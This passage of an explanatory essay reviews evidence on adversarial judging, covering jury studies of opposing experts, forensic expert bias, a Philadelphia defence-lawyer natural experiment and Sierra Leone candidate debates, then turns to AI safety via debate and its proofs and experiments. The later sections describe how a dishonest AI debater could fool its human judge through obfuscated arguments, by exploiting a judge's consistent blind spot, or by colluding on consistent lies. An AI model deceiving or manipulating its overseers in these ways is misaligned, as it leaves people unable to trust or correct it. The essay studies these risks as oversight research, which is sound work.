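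An opposing expert could in principle point these flaws out. Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, gave mock jurors a written trial transcript in which the defence called a scientific expert. They varied the quality of the expert's research and whether the prosecution called no expert, one who gave standard opposing testimony, or one who criticised the first expert's methods.

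The second expert made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony instead of helping them tell sound research from flawed research. Jurors also gave more guilty verdicts when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not the defence expert's research was valid and whether or not the prosecution's expert discussed that research's methods. A prosecutor could therefore have gained by calling an expert to oppose a sound study.

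Scepticism of this kind can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how much of the research is sound. Suppose jurors accept 60 per cent of expert testimony, whether the research behind it is sound or not, and an opposing expert reduces this to 40 per cent. If four in five studies are sound, the share of studies the jurors judge correctly falls from 56 to 44 per cent. If only one in five is sound, it rises from 44 to 56 per cent. In both cases, the jurors are no better at telling good research from bad.

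Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, traces the effect to what jurors assume when experts disagree. They assume that the experts are saying what they were paid to say, and that scientists have reached no consensus. The first assumption is often sensible, but the second can be badly wrong, as in the earlier example where eight engineers in ten agreed.

Some courts in Australia and Canada have the two experts write a joint report before the trial and then testify together about whatever they still dispute. This could keep jurors from overestimating how much these two disagree, but the jurors still wouldn't learn what the other eight engineers think.

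More recent work also suggests that doubting evidence is different from understanding it. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes a mock-jury experiment by Hans and her colleagues in which community residents with more reservations about science understood DNA evidence less accurately. This is only a correlation, and people may come to distrust science because they find it hard. Hans also discusses an older experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Each group found the study on its own side more convincing, and their views moved further apart. Reading both studies made them more critical, but mainly of the evidence they already disliked.

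### What cross-examination can show a juror

In Kovera's experiments, cross-examination by a scientifically informed lawyer helped jurors notice that a study had no control group. It didn't help them notice that a study failed to measure what it was meant to measure, or that a psychological test gave unreliable results.

A missing control group may be easier to explain than an unreliable test. If an expert says that 30 per cent of walls built with a certain cement cracked within ten years, a lawyer can ask how many walls built without it cracked. A juror can see at once why she needs the second number. But to understand why a test is unreliable, she may need to know how researchers measure reliability and how much of it is enough.

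Cross-examination can also attack an expert without showing that anything is wrong. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a trial in which each side chooses what evidence to reveal and a cross-examiner tries to persuade the court that the other side has withheld evidence. They find that without suitable safeguards, cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse. Their result is theoretical, but it fits Pound's complaint that lawyers could discredit a witness whether or not she deserved it.

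Opposing experts did help jurors in one of Kovera's studies, published with Jones in 2015. The second expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in the first expert's study and explain why they undermined its conclusions. As with the reasons in the maths experiment, jurors who could follow the argument didn't have to decide which expert to trust. A demonstration would be less useful if the other side could produce an equally convincing one against a sound study.

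## What does evidence from real courts and elections show?

Researchers could check the verdicts in simulated trials because they had made up the cases. In a real trial, there is usually no better evidence of whether the jury was right than the evidence it heard. Researchers who study real courts and elections therefore have to measure something other than accuracy, and no field study seems to have isolated how debate over uncheckable claims affects how often a judge is right.

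### Substitutes for a known right answer

One substitute is to ask the presiding judge how she would have decided the case. In the survey that Tullock used, judge and jury agreed about three-quarters of the time. If each was right in 85 per cent of cases and their mistakes were independent, they would agree in 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 per cent. But they hear the same witnesses, so their mistakes may not be independent. Suppose well-rehearsed witnesses fool both of them in 20 cases out of 100, and they disagree in another 25, with each right about half the time. They would still agree in 75 per cent of cases, but each would be right in only about two-thirds. And since both heard both sides, we can't tell from their agreement what either would have decided after hearing only one.

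A later exoneration, for instance through DNA, reveals a wrong verdict. In 2014, Samuel Gross and colleagues used exonerations to estimate that at least 4 per cent of people sentenced to death in the United States were innocent. But exonerations happen only if somebody reopens the case, and they reveal almost nothing about guilty people whom juries acquitted. There is also no comparable estimate for inquisitorial courts.

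Random assignment can show what affects verdicts besides the truth. If a court gives similar cases to two groups of lawyers by rota, the evidence should be equally strong in both groups on average, so a large difference in outcomes must come from the lawyers. The difference doesn't show which verdicts were wrong. In elections, researchers can test whether voters know facts such as what a candidate has promised, but not whether they chose the better candidate.

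### The same file, scored for different sides

Pound complained that expert witnesses had become partisans. It is hard to tell from real cases whether being hired by one side biases experts, because lawyers look for experts who already lean their way. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues avoided this problem in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) by deceiving experts about which side had hired them.

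*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment with experienced forensic psychiatrists and psychologists. Researchers offered them a free two-day course on assessing sex offenders, and in return the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency. Weeks later, 108 of them came back, met a real lawyer and scored offenders' files. All of them had the same four files, but some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

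The experts used the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), a 40-point scale that requires them to judge traits such as lack of remorse, and the Static-99R, which mostly counts facts such as age and earlier convictions. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that, on the three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. When each prosecution expert is paired with each defence expert, the prosecution expert's score is more than six points higher in nearly a third of the pairs.

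*Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) reports that the largest difference between prosecution and defence experts' scores was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

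The effect was weaker on the Static-99R, which requires less subjective judgment, according to Palo Alto University. Anyone can look up an offender's age and record, so experts have little room to favor their own side. Comparing only two instruments gives weak evidence, but we would expect this difference if partisanship matters less when others can check the claim.

Many of these experts probably believed their own scores. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that being hired makes an expert feel part of a team, and that he may then unconsciously give more weight to evidence that helps it. If so, the cheap-talk models, in which the expert knows the truth and chooses what to say, don't quite describe him. The fines that worked well in the maths experiment might also do little, because he doesn't think he is lying.

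Averaging the two sides' scores would cancel the bias only if both sides erred equally in opposite directions. Suppose a neutral expert would score an offender at 25. If the prosecution's expert says 26.5 and the defence's says 23.5, the average is right. If they say 28 and 25, the gap is the same but the average is 1.5 points too high. Murrie and Boccaccini's team compared only the two partisan groups, so their experiment can't show whether one side moved or both did. It also had nobody in the role of judge, so it measured the gap between hired experts' scores but not how often that gap would lead a court to a wrong decision.

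Selection by lawyers could separate the experts even further. Suppose each side's lawyer privately consults three impartial experts and calls the one whose score helps that side most. If scores follow a bell curve, the chosen score is on average 0.85 standard deviations from the mean, so the two experts who testify would be about 1.7 standard deviations apart. That is twice the largest gap in the experiment, even though none of the six experts favored the side that consulted them.

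Experts also choose which side they will work for. Neal asked 206 forensic psychologists, all in places with the death penalty, whether they would evaluate defendants in capital cases for the defence, the prosecution or the court. About two-thirds said they would work for any of them, and a fifth for none. Nine per cent would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. The defence-only group opposed the death penalty most strongly. These are stated intentions from a postal survey that most recipients didn't return, so they may not match what psychologists do when a lawyer asks to hire them.

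### Experts chosen by the court

Langbein preferred experts chosen by the court, but nobody seems to have compared real courts to see whether those that appoint experts decide more accurately than those that let the parties choose them. In a 1993 survey for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found that only about one federal judge in five had ever appointed an expert. Those who had nearly always decided in line with the expert's advice. This shows that the experts had influence, but it doesn't show that the decisions were correct, since a judge who always follows an expert will also repeat the expert's mistakes.

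The same gap exists for opposing experts who testify together, as some do in Australia. Judges there have praised the practice, and it may well make testimony easier to follow, but that doesn't necessarily mean judges decide cases correctly.

Researchers could repeat the experiment on sex offenders' files with a third group of experts, who believe that the court has hired them. Their scores would show which of the partisan groups had shifted its scores. To learn whose scores were most accurate, the researchers would also need files on offenders who had since been released, so that they could see who reoffended.

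### What difference a defence lawyer makes

Better evidence about lawyers comes from a natural experiment in Philadelphia, which Anderson and Heaton (2012) studied in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* From 1993, every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer went to the Defender Association, a non-profit office of public defenders. A judge appointed a private lawyer for each of the others. The public defenders earned a salary and worked in pairs, with help from investigators. An appointed lawyer received a flat $2,000 to prepare a case for trial and up to $400 for each day in court.

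Anderson and Heaton studied 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. The rota sent 480 of them to the public defenders and 2,677 to appointed lawyers, but many changed lawyers because of a conflict of interest or because they hired their own. By the formal arraignment, an early court hearing, 59 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second had a public defender. Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would mix the lawyers' effect with the reasons for switching, so Anderson and Heaton compared the groups as the rota had formed them and scaled up the difference to account for those who switched.

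Of the defendants assigned by rota to appointed lawyers, 26.2 per cent received a life sentence, compared with 19.5 per cent of those assigned to public defenders. This 6.7-point gap understates the effect of having a public defender, because being assigned one raised the chance of actually having one by only 44 percentage points. Dividing 6.7 by 0.44 gives an effect of about 15 points. After adjusting for the defendants' backgrounds and charges, Anderson and Heaton estimate that having a public defender reduced the chance of a life sentence by 16 points, or 62 per cent.

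By the same method, public defenders reduced the expected time in prison by 2.6 years, or 24 per cent, and the murder conviction rate by 11 points, or 19 per cent. The figure for murder convictions is the shakiest. Without the adjustments it is only 5 points and not statistically significant, and even the adjusted figure fails a stricter test that allows for the number of outcomes they examined. The share of defendants guilty of at least one charge was about 80 per cent in both groups. (Anderson had himself worked for eight years in a unit of the Defender Association, which the paper discloses.)

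The rota made the two groups of defendants similar, so they should have deserved similar outcomes. If the 11-point difference is real, the two murder conviction rates can't both be correct, and the two error rates must add up to at least 11 per cent. But the comparison can't show which rate was closer to the truth. Appointed lawyers may have let juries convict clients of murder when those clients were guilty of something less, or public defenders may have helped murderers avoid murder convictions. Interviews with Philadelphia judges and lawyers suggested that appointed lawyers prepared less, which makes the first explanation more plausible, though good preparation helps guilty clients too.

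Much of the difference may come from guilty pleas, where no jury weighed two competing accounts. Among defendants sent to appointed lawyers, 28 per cent pleaded guilty, and having a public defender raised that rate by 21 percentage points. Anderson and Heaton suggest that public defenders persuaded more clients to admit a lesser charge and so avoid a murder conviction. Among defendants who didn't plead guilty, the published percentages imply that 72 per cent of the appointed lawyers' group were convicted of something, compared with 66 per cent of the public defenders' group. That could mean that public defenders argued better in court, or only that they were better at choosing which cases to take there.

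Comparing defendants in the same case comes closer to isolating what happens in court, because the police work is the same for both. In 89 cases with two defendants, one had a public defender and the other an appointed lawyer. The public defenders won complete acquittals for 25 of their clients, and the appointed lawyers for 16 of theirs. However, one defendant may have been more deeply involved in the crime than the other, and some defendants had switched lawyers.

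Studies of less serious crimes also found that lawyers affect sentences. Anderson and Heaton report that Abrams and Yoon studied cases randomly assigned among public defenders in Nevada and found that sentences were 1.7 per cent shorter for each extra year of a lawyer's experience. Iyengar found that public defenders in federal courts reduced expected sentences by 16 per cent compared with appointed lawyers.

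A murder trial differs from a debate between two experts whose claims the judge can't check. Jurors know which side each lawyer is on, but they also see physical evidence and hear sworn witnesses, and a public defender's investigators help to find both. The Philadelphia results therefore support Frank's worry about defendants who can't pay for an investigation more than they support any claim about persuasive speech.

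### Candidate debates in Sierra Leone

In an election the voters are the judges, and the candidates are advocates whose parties everyone knows. *Debates* (Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster, 2018) studied the 2012 parliamentary election in Sierra Leone, where about 70 per cent of adults couldn't read and fewer than 10 per cent owned a television. Search for Common Ground, a civil society organisation, filmed debates between candidates in 14 constituencies. In the five weeks before the vote, it showed them on outdoor screens at 112 polling centres that the researchers had chosen at random from 224. Survey teams questioned voters at all 224 around election day.

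| | No screening | Effect of a screening |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the first spending priority of one main party's candidate | 14% | +15 points |
| Knew roughly how large an MP's local development fund was | 3.4% | +14 points |
| Voted for a candidate who shared their own first spending priority | 42.5% | +9 points |
| Voted for the candidate whom an expert panel judged the better debater | 62% | +3.5 points |

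Across all 16 questions about political knowledge, the debate screenings raised voters' scores by 0.30 standard deviations, and one to five weeks later voters still remembered what they had learned. Some of this knowledge probably came from the neutral moderator rather than the candidates, because the moderator opened each debate by explaining what an MP does.

The better match between voters and candidates is harder to interpret. Suppose a woman who wants more money for roads learns from a debate that her candidate puts schools first. She may switch to a candidate who prefers roads, or she may decide that schools matter more. Both responses improve the match, but only the first means she used the debate to find a candidate who suited her. Bidwell and colleagues couldn't tell the two apart because they hadn't asked voters in the comparison group about their policy views beforehand.

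The extra votes for the better debater don't prove that voters judged accurately either, since a good debater may make a poor MP. In the constituency where the audience thought the locally weaker party had won the debate, the screenings raised its candidate's vote share by 19 percentage points from 26 per cent. This estimate is imprecise, and Bidwell and colleagues hadn't planned the comparison, but it suggests that debates can move votes when they surprise people.

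Candidates also visited the places with screenings more often and gave out more gifts there, which may have won some of the votes. To separate the debate's effect from the effects of the crowd and the gifts, the researchers showed the same videos to other voters privately, on tablets, and played a third group an audio summary of the candidates' policies and qualifications. The summary taught people nearly as much as the debate, but only the debate improved the match between voters' policy views and their candidate's. Nobody heard just one candidate, so we can't tell from the experiment what the second speaker added.

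A candidate's description of his own plans isn't much like an engineer's opinion about steel, because the candidate is the best authority on what he intends and because voters want different things, so no single answer pleases everyone. When one answer did seem safe, the candidates mostly gave it. For example, only two strongly objected to a bill reserving 30 per cent of government posts for women, and the screenings didn't improve the match between voters and candidates on that issue.

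Promises can also become harder to break when many people have heard them. Each MP received about $11,000 a year for travel and local development. In 14 comparison constituencies without debates, MPs spent 36 per cent of their first payment on projects that the researchers could verify. That share was about 55 percentage points higher among MPs who had debated. The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 28 MPs, but it suggests that some candidates felt bound by what they had said on film.

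### Televised debates in richer countries

Le Pennec and Pons (2019), in *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, found no such effect on voters elsewhere. They collected surveys from 62 elections in ten countries, mostly in Europe and North America, with 253,000 observations. Each survey asked people how they meant to vote and then, after the election, how they had voted. Two months before the election, 71 per cent stated the same choice that they later reported as their vote. By the day before, that share had risen by 17 percentage points.

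Le Pennec and Pons looked at 56 televised debates in 31 of the elections to see whether debates caused part of this rise. Suppose a debate persuades Maria to switch parties, and she sticks to her new choice. Her stated intention will match her eventual vote if she is interviewed the day after the debate, but not if she is interviewed the day before. A debate that changes many minds should therefore produce a jump in the share of matching answers. The debates took place at different points in different campaigns, so Le Pennec and Pons could separate such a jump from the steady rise as an election approaches.

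They found no jump, even among people who said they had watched. Their estimates rule out an average effect of more than half a percentage point, about 3 per cent of the total rise over two months. A debate could leave the average unchanged if it permanently won over some voters and swayed others for a few days. Predicted vote shares did move slightly more from day to day around debates, but large, lasting effects are very unlikely.

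This result shows only whether people had made up their minds, and they may have decided wrongly. It is also weak evidence about debates between two experts whose claims cannot be checked, because voters know each candidate's party, journalists check many of the claims, and most people have heard both sides' arguments before the debate begins.

### Why the two results differ

The difference in what the two research teams measured can't explain the gap between their results. If debates had permanently changed the votes of 3.5 per cent of people in the elections Le Pennec and Pons studied, the share of matching answers would have risen by about 3.5 points, which is seven times the largest effect they consider possible.

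A more likely reason, which Le Pennec and Pons suggest, is that voters in Sierra Leone had little other political information. Only one in four could name a single duty of an MP. Voters who watch a televised debate between candidates for prime minister have already had months of news, so the debate adds far less to what they know. The outdoor screenings in Sierra Leone were also unusual events that drew large crowds and extra campaigning, and they raised voters' knowledge roughly twice as much as watching the same debate alone on a tablet did.

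Effects may also fade faster where there is more news. Le Pennec and Pons describe a laboratory experiment by Fridkin and colleagues in which 145 people watched the last American presidential debate of 2004, and their opinions of the candidates changed considerably right afterwards. In their own data, Le Pennec and Pons found no effect on voting intentions one to three days after a debate. In Sierra Leone, voters may have heard little in the following weeks to replace what they had learned.

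## Is AI debate cheap talk?

Unlike a juror, a person who trains an AI system also shapes how it answers later questions, because the training rewards the answers she approves of. If she can't evaluate the answers, she may reward ones that only look right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed AI debate as a way to avoid this.

Irving and colleagues started from tasks that people can supervise directly. A person can label photographs, and a system can learn by imitating her. She can't do a robot's backflip, but she can see whether it went well. Answers to harder questions have flaws too subtle for her to notice. A second system could point them out, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the reply. They suggested letting the two systems keep responding to each other until the judge knew enough to decide.

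They compared this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion program's move is good, but she can watch two copies of the program play on from that position and count the score at the end.

### The rules

In the basic version, two AI systems receive a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. One system's gain is the other's loss. After training, users need only the answers, so the systems don't have to debate every question.

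Unlike the engineers in the wall case, the debaters choose which answers to defend, and both may choose the same one. If they choose differently, they become opposing advocates, and cheap-talk theory implies that the judge should ignore them. Irving and colleagues hoped she could still learn from the debaters' arguments, because they believed that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They proved a related result for an idealised game, but didn't prove this claim for debates in ordinary language.

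### Splitting a long sum

For example, suppose the game is about the total of eight repair invoices, which are for 3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 6, 1 and 8 thousand dollars. The correct total is 36 thousand. The judge can add two numbers but has no time to add all eight. One debater, the proposer, claims the total is 40 thousand, and the other, the challenger, says it is 36 thousand.

The proposer must now give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to 40. The true subtotals are 17 and 19, so at least one of the proposer's must be false. The proposer says 17 and 23, and the challenger disputes the 23. The proposer must then split that half, and says the first two invoices in it total 10 and the last two total 13. The challenger disputes the 13. The judge looks at the last two invoices, adds 1 and 8, and gets 9, so the proposer loses.

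The judge has done three additions instead of seven. With 1,024 invoices she would do ten instead of 1,023, and with about a million she would do 20. If the proposer had stated the correct total, 36, it could have given true subtotals throughout, and the challenger could not have won. So the proposer's best strategy is to give the right total at the start.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the question, however long it takes. One of their examples is counting the primes below an enormous number. The debaters split the disputed range until the judge only has to test whether one number is prime.

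The proof relies on the fact that any problem in PSPACE can be written as a question about whether the first player in a game can force a win, whatever the second player does. The proposer plays first and the challenger replies, and the judge needs only a quick test to see who won the finished game. The proposer can force a win if the answer is yes, and the challenger can if it is no. A judge with the same abilities who only checks a single system's proof can settle a class of problems called NP, which computer scientists believe is much smaller than PSPACE. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because the theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power and no real system will solve every problem in PSPACE.

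### When the judge can't check the last claim

Now suppose that the invoices were lost after both debaters read them. The debate proceeds as before until the last two invoices. The proposer says they were for 1 and 12, and the challenger says 1 and 8. The judge has narrowed a dispute about eight invoices to a dispute about one, but she can't settle it. If the invoices had been for 1 and 12, an honest proposer and a dishonest challenger would have made these same claims. The imitation argument therefore applies again, and the debate doesn't help her. Irving and colleagues accept this limit, noting that two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

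*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in a proof. Two versions of the facts differ in a single bit (a 0 or a 1) and have different right answers. One debater argues as it honestly would under the first version, and the other as it honestly would under the second. The resulting transcript fits both versions, so a judge who doesn't check that bit gives the same verdict in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

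AI debate is therefore not cheap talk when the judge can check the claim that the debaters end up disputing. It is closer to models in which experts choose which checkable evidence the judge looks at. The proposer's earlier statements aren't cheap talk either, because they limit what it can say later. After it claimed 23 for the second half, it had to give two figures that added up to 23. In an experiment with images, Irving and colleagues found that a lying debater did much better when it didn't have to commit to one false answer in advance.

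Whether the judge can check the last claim depends partly on why the debaters know more than she does. If they are only better at calculating, they can reduce the dispute to a step that she can redo. If they have information that she lacks, she needs some way to see it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, 2026) think that an AI system's advantage will probably come less from computing power than from having learned facts about the world that people haven't. That would make the proof about PSPACE less relevant. When a question depends on a long document, the debaters can show the judge short passages from it. But if the evidence is gone, like the rubble in the wall case, the judge can't check two AI systems' claims about it, just as she couldn't check the two engineers' claims.

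### Is a lie harder to defend in ordinary language?

A false total always has a false part, and the judge can recognise that part once the debaters reach it. Ordinary arguments may not work this way. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska, and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements, so the debate has to continue until neither side can change her mind again. If every statement still changes her opinion at the end, the debate isn't working. Researchers can measure this by asking for her opinion throughout the debate.

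Some arguments don't reduce to one decisive point, because the conclusion may rest on many weak pieces of evidence or on a concept the judge doesn't understand. Irving and colleagues also worry about unequal debaters, since a much stronger debater may tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Training a single model to play both sides makes them equal. But training could still go wrong if both debaters learned to be honest, lost the ability to refute lies because they no longer practiced it, and then one of them began to lie again.

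### Errors that nobody can find

To know which half of the invoices to dispute, the challenger had to know the true subtotals. Eight invoices are easy to add up, but no computer could count the primes below a 100-digit number by checking every number. An honest debater in the original protocol may therefore need far more computing power than any real system has.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. The protocols can also check AI systems that behave partly at random. The original method of splitting a process in half doesn't work for these systems, because a dishonest debater can choose random events that are each plausible but together lead to a very unlikely result.

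The drawback is that the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a computer program. The system would have to explain in advance why every piece of the code works, although the judge would check only a small part of the explanation.

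If the debaters leave out the full explanation and split the claim as they go, a dishonest debater can divide a false claim into so many parts that nobody can find which part is false. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments.

For example, a proposer claims that 8,633 is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that none contains a factor. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know the claim is false. To win, however, the challenger must say which range contains a factor. This is easy for 8,633, which is 89 × 97. But nobody knows a practical way to find the factors when a number is the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long, and a widely used form of encryption depends on that difficulty. For such a number, the challenger can only guess,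 and will almost certainly choose a range that contains no factor.

The judge can't solve this problem by believing a challenger that says "there is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it". Unless she can run the quick test herself, that statement is cheap talk, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about any long, correct argument.

### Estimating instead of finding the error

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and his co-authors introduced in 2025, the challenger no longer has to find the error. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one the judge can check. The prover gains if the next stage shows an error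 in the direction it predicted, and loses if the error is in the other direction.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that a number is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges. One range contains a factor, but neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each range a 90 per cent chance of being free of factors, and says that exactly one isn't. If the prover picks a range at random and says that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so its average gain is

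0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover can't profit from an error that it can't find either, and the estimator can safely give the original claim a low probability.

But a dishonest estimator can use the same numbers against an honest prover. Suppose the number is prime, so all ten ranges are free of factors. The estimator can still put the probability of this at 90 per cent for each range and insist that one of them contains a factor. It is then completely wrong about the original claim but only ten percentage points out on each range, so the prover gains little by exposing it. Splitting the claim into more ranges makes each error even smaller.

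The protocol therefore requires the prover to have a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion wouldn't change if a few of its parts were wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two-thirds of the studies on it. The majority would be overturned only if a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) were wrong. To reject the conclusion, an estimator would have to doubt the favourable studies by about 25 percentage points on average, and an honest prover could gain from an error that large.

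The prover must also know the answers to the smaller claims. When both conditions hold on nearly all questions, training that reaches the right equilibrium produces a prover that answers nearly all of them correctly. An honest prover with only unstable arguments loses, so the protocol can reject true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safer than accepting false ones.

This guarantee is weaker than the original because it holds only on average over many questions, and because the estimator's winning strategy depends on the strategy the prover has already chosen. The proof shows that a good estimator exists and needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, provided that each claim has few parts. But the proof's procedure for constructing the estimator needs the right answers, so nobody can run it. It is not known whether ordinary training would find such an estimator.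 Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version.

### Picking a claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. The proposer splits its claim into parts and says which are true. The challenger can either show that the argument is too fragile, in which case the proposer loses, or pick one part at random to debate further, with probabilities calculated from how much each part matters.

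For example, suppose the judge should accept a claim if most of the 99 papers on it are sound and support it. The proposer names 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the proposer must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has a better than one-in-four chance of finding an error, even if it can't tell which papers are sound. If the proposer had named only 50 papers, a single error could have changed the conclusion. The challenger would have had a one-in-50 chance of finding it, so it would object that the argument was too fragile.

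If the judge can't assess a paper directly, the debaters split the claim about that paper in the same way. With three such levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of exposing a false claim. About 190 debates would expose it with 95 per cent probability, whereas the full argument could have roughly 970,000 (99³) parts at the lowest level.

This guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can work with substantially fewer human judgments if it uses them only as answers to questions and assumes nothing about how people reach them.

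However, if the judge sometimes rejects true claims, one defeat in 190 debates does not show that the proposer lied. If she mistakenly rejects one true claim in 100, an honest proposer has an 85 per cent chance of losing at least one of the 190 debates. The judge would then have to count defeats over more debates.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured the judge's work by the number of bits she has to read. The proposer writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the challenger names one step it says is wrong. The judge reads the step's number, the proposer's result for it, and its two inputs. For a calculation of about a million steps, she reads 20 bits to find the step and three more to check it.

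They also proved that she can't do much better. If the right answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, she must read about 20 bits, and choosing at random which bits to read would save her very few. They take this as strong support for debate as a practical method. That seems too optimistic, because their proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the false step in an obfuscated argument. Counting bits also doesn't measure how hard each judgment is. A verdict on whether a scientific paper is sound is a single bit, but a person might need a week to reach it.

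### When the judge checks wrongly

All these guarantees rely on the judge's answer to the final question. Li and colleagues define the truth of the final claim as whatever the human judge says it is. If she has a consistent blind spot, the debaters can learn to exploit it.

In the example of the eight invoices, the judge might always read a handwritten 7 as a 1. An honest proposer gives the correct total, 36, but a challenger that knows her habit says 30. The challenger disputes the half containing the 7, and then the pair of invoices for 2 and 7. The proposer says that they come to 9, but the judge gets 3 and rules against the proposer. Debaters that had learned to win would both say 30. If she checked one pair at random, she would see the 7 only one time in four, but the debate leads her straight to it. Debate can therefore lead a judge with this one habit to the wrong total on every bill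 that contains a 7.

Irving and colleagues discuss a similar danger, that people accept arguments that support what they already believe. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, choosing or training better ones, and learning which questions people can't judge. A majority vote would correct occasional misreadings, but not a habit that most judges shared.

The protocols differ in how well they tolerate the judge's mistakes. When she checks a single step of a calculation, as in the protocol that saves her reading time, one wrong check can reverse the verdict. Stable arguments leave more room for error. If 66 of 99 papers are sound and support a claim, she could wrongly reject 16 of them and still accept a majority. But if only 40 are sound and another 20 are flawed papers from a journal she always trusts, she would accept 60 of the 99, and the debate would confirm a false claim.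 In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave such systematic human errors to future protocols.

### When the debaters don't know the judge's standard

The theory so far mostly assumes that the debaters know how the judge will decide, but in practice they have to learn this from her verdicts. Lechner and colleagues studied debates over a series of questions, where the debaters see each verdict but never learn the right answer. They found that the way researchers score the debaters matters.

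A challenger that cares only about how many debates it could lose in the worst case has no reason to try, because the proposer might always be right, and then the challenger would lose every debate whatever it said. In one of Lechner and colleagues' examples, a challenger that goes along with the proposer is playing optimally, and one time in four the pair start with a wrong answer and repeat it forever. If the challenger is scored only on losses it could have avoided, the expected number of mistakes in this example falls to at most 1.5. But in another example, opposed debaters scored this way can be wrong half the time, while debaters that cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake.

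A few wrong verdicts can also cause many mistakes. When a system learns from labelled examples, k wrong labels eventually cause little more than k extra mistakes. Lechner and colleagues constructed debate cases in which, with k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to k × d, where d is the number of mistakes the best learner would make with a perfect judge. This happens even if the debaters cooperate. These are worst cases, so they don't show how often this would happen.

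Lechner and colleagues suggest more research on training debaters to cooperate. But their cooperating debaters both want to find the right answer, and people proposed debate because they couldn't be sure that AI systems would want this. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but decided against it. Nobody could define honesty precisely enough to reward it, so they feared that the two systems would agree on lies that sounded consistent.

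## Does AI debate make judges more accurate?

Researchers usually test AI debate on questions with known answers, so they can count how often the judge is right. Language models don't play the ideal strategies that the proofs assume, so the results depend heavily on how well the models defend a false answer and whether the judge has any way to catch them.

### Debates about a hidden passage

In the first experiments, people served as both debaters and judges. Parrish and colleagues (2022) took questions from QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, and gave judges one or two turns of argument for the competing answers. This didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

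Later experiments let the debaters read the passage but hid it from the judge. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with *consultancy*, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer. This was true when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues (2024) did find an improvement with language models as debaters, and judges became even more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

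In these experiments the debaters could quote the passage, and the judge could tell a genuine quotation from an invented one. Suppose the question is why a woman in a story left her village. One debater says she was bored. The other says the villagers drove her out, and quotes a line in which a neighbour bars his door to her. The judge knows that this line is in the story. The first debater can leave it out, but can't invent a line in which the neighbour begs her to stay without the judge noticing. The quotations are checkable evidence, so we can learn little from the results about experts who can offer only their word. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Some of the gain probably came from debaters finding the relevant lines for the judge.

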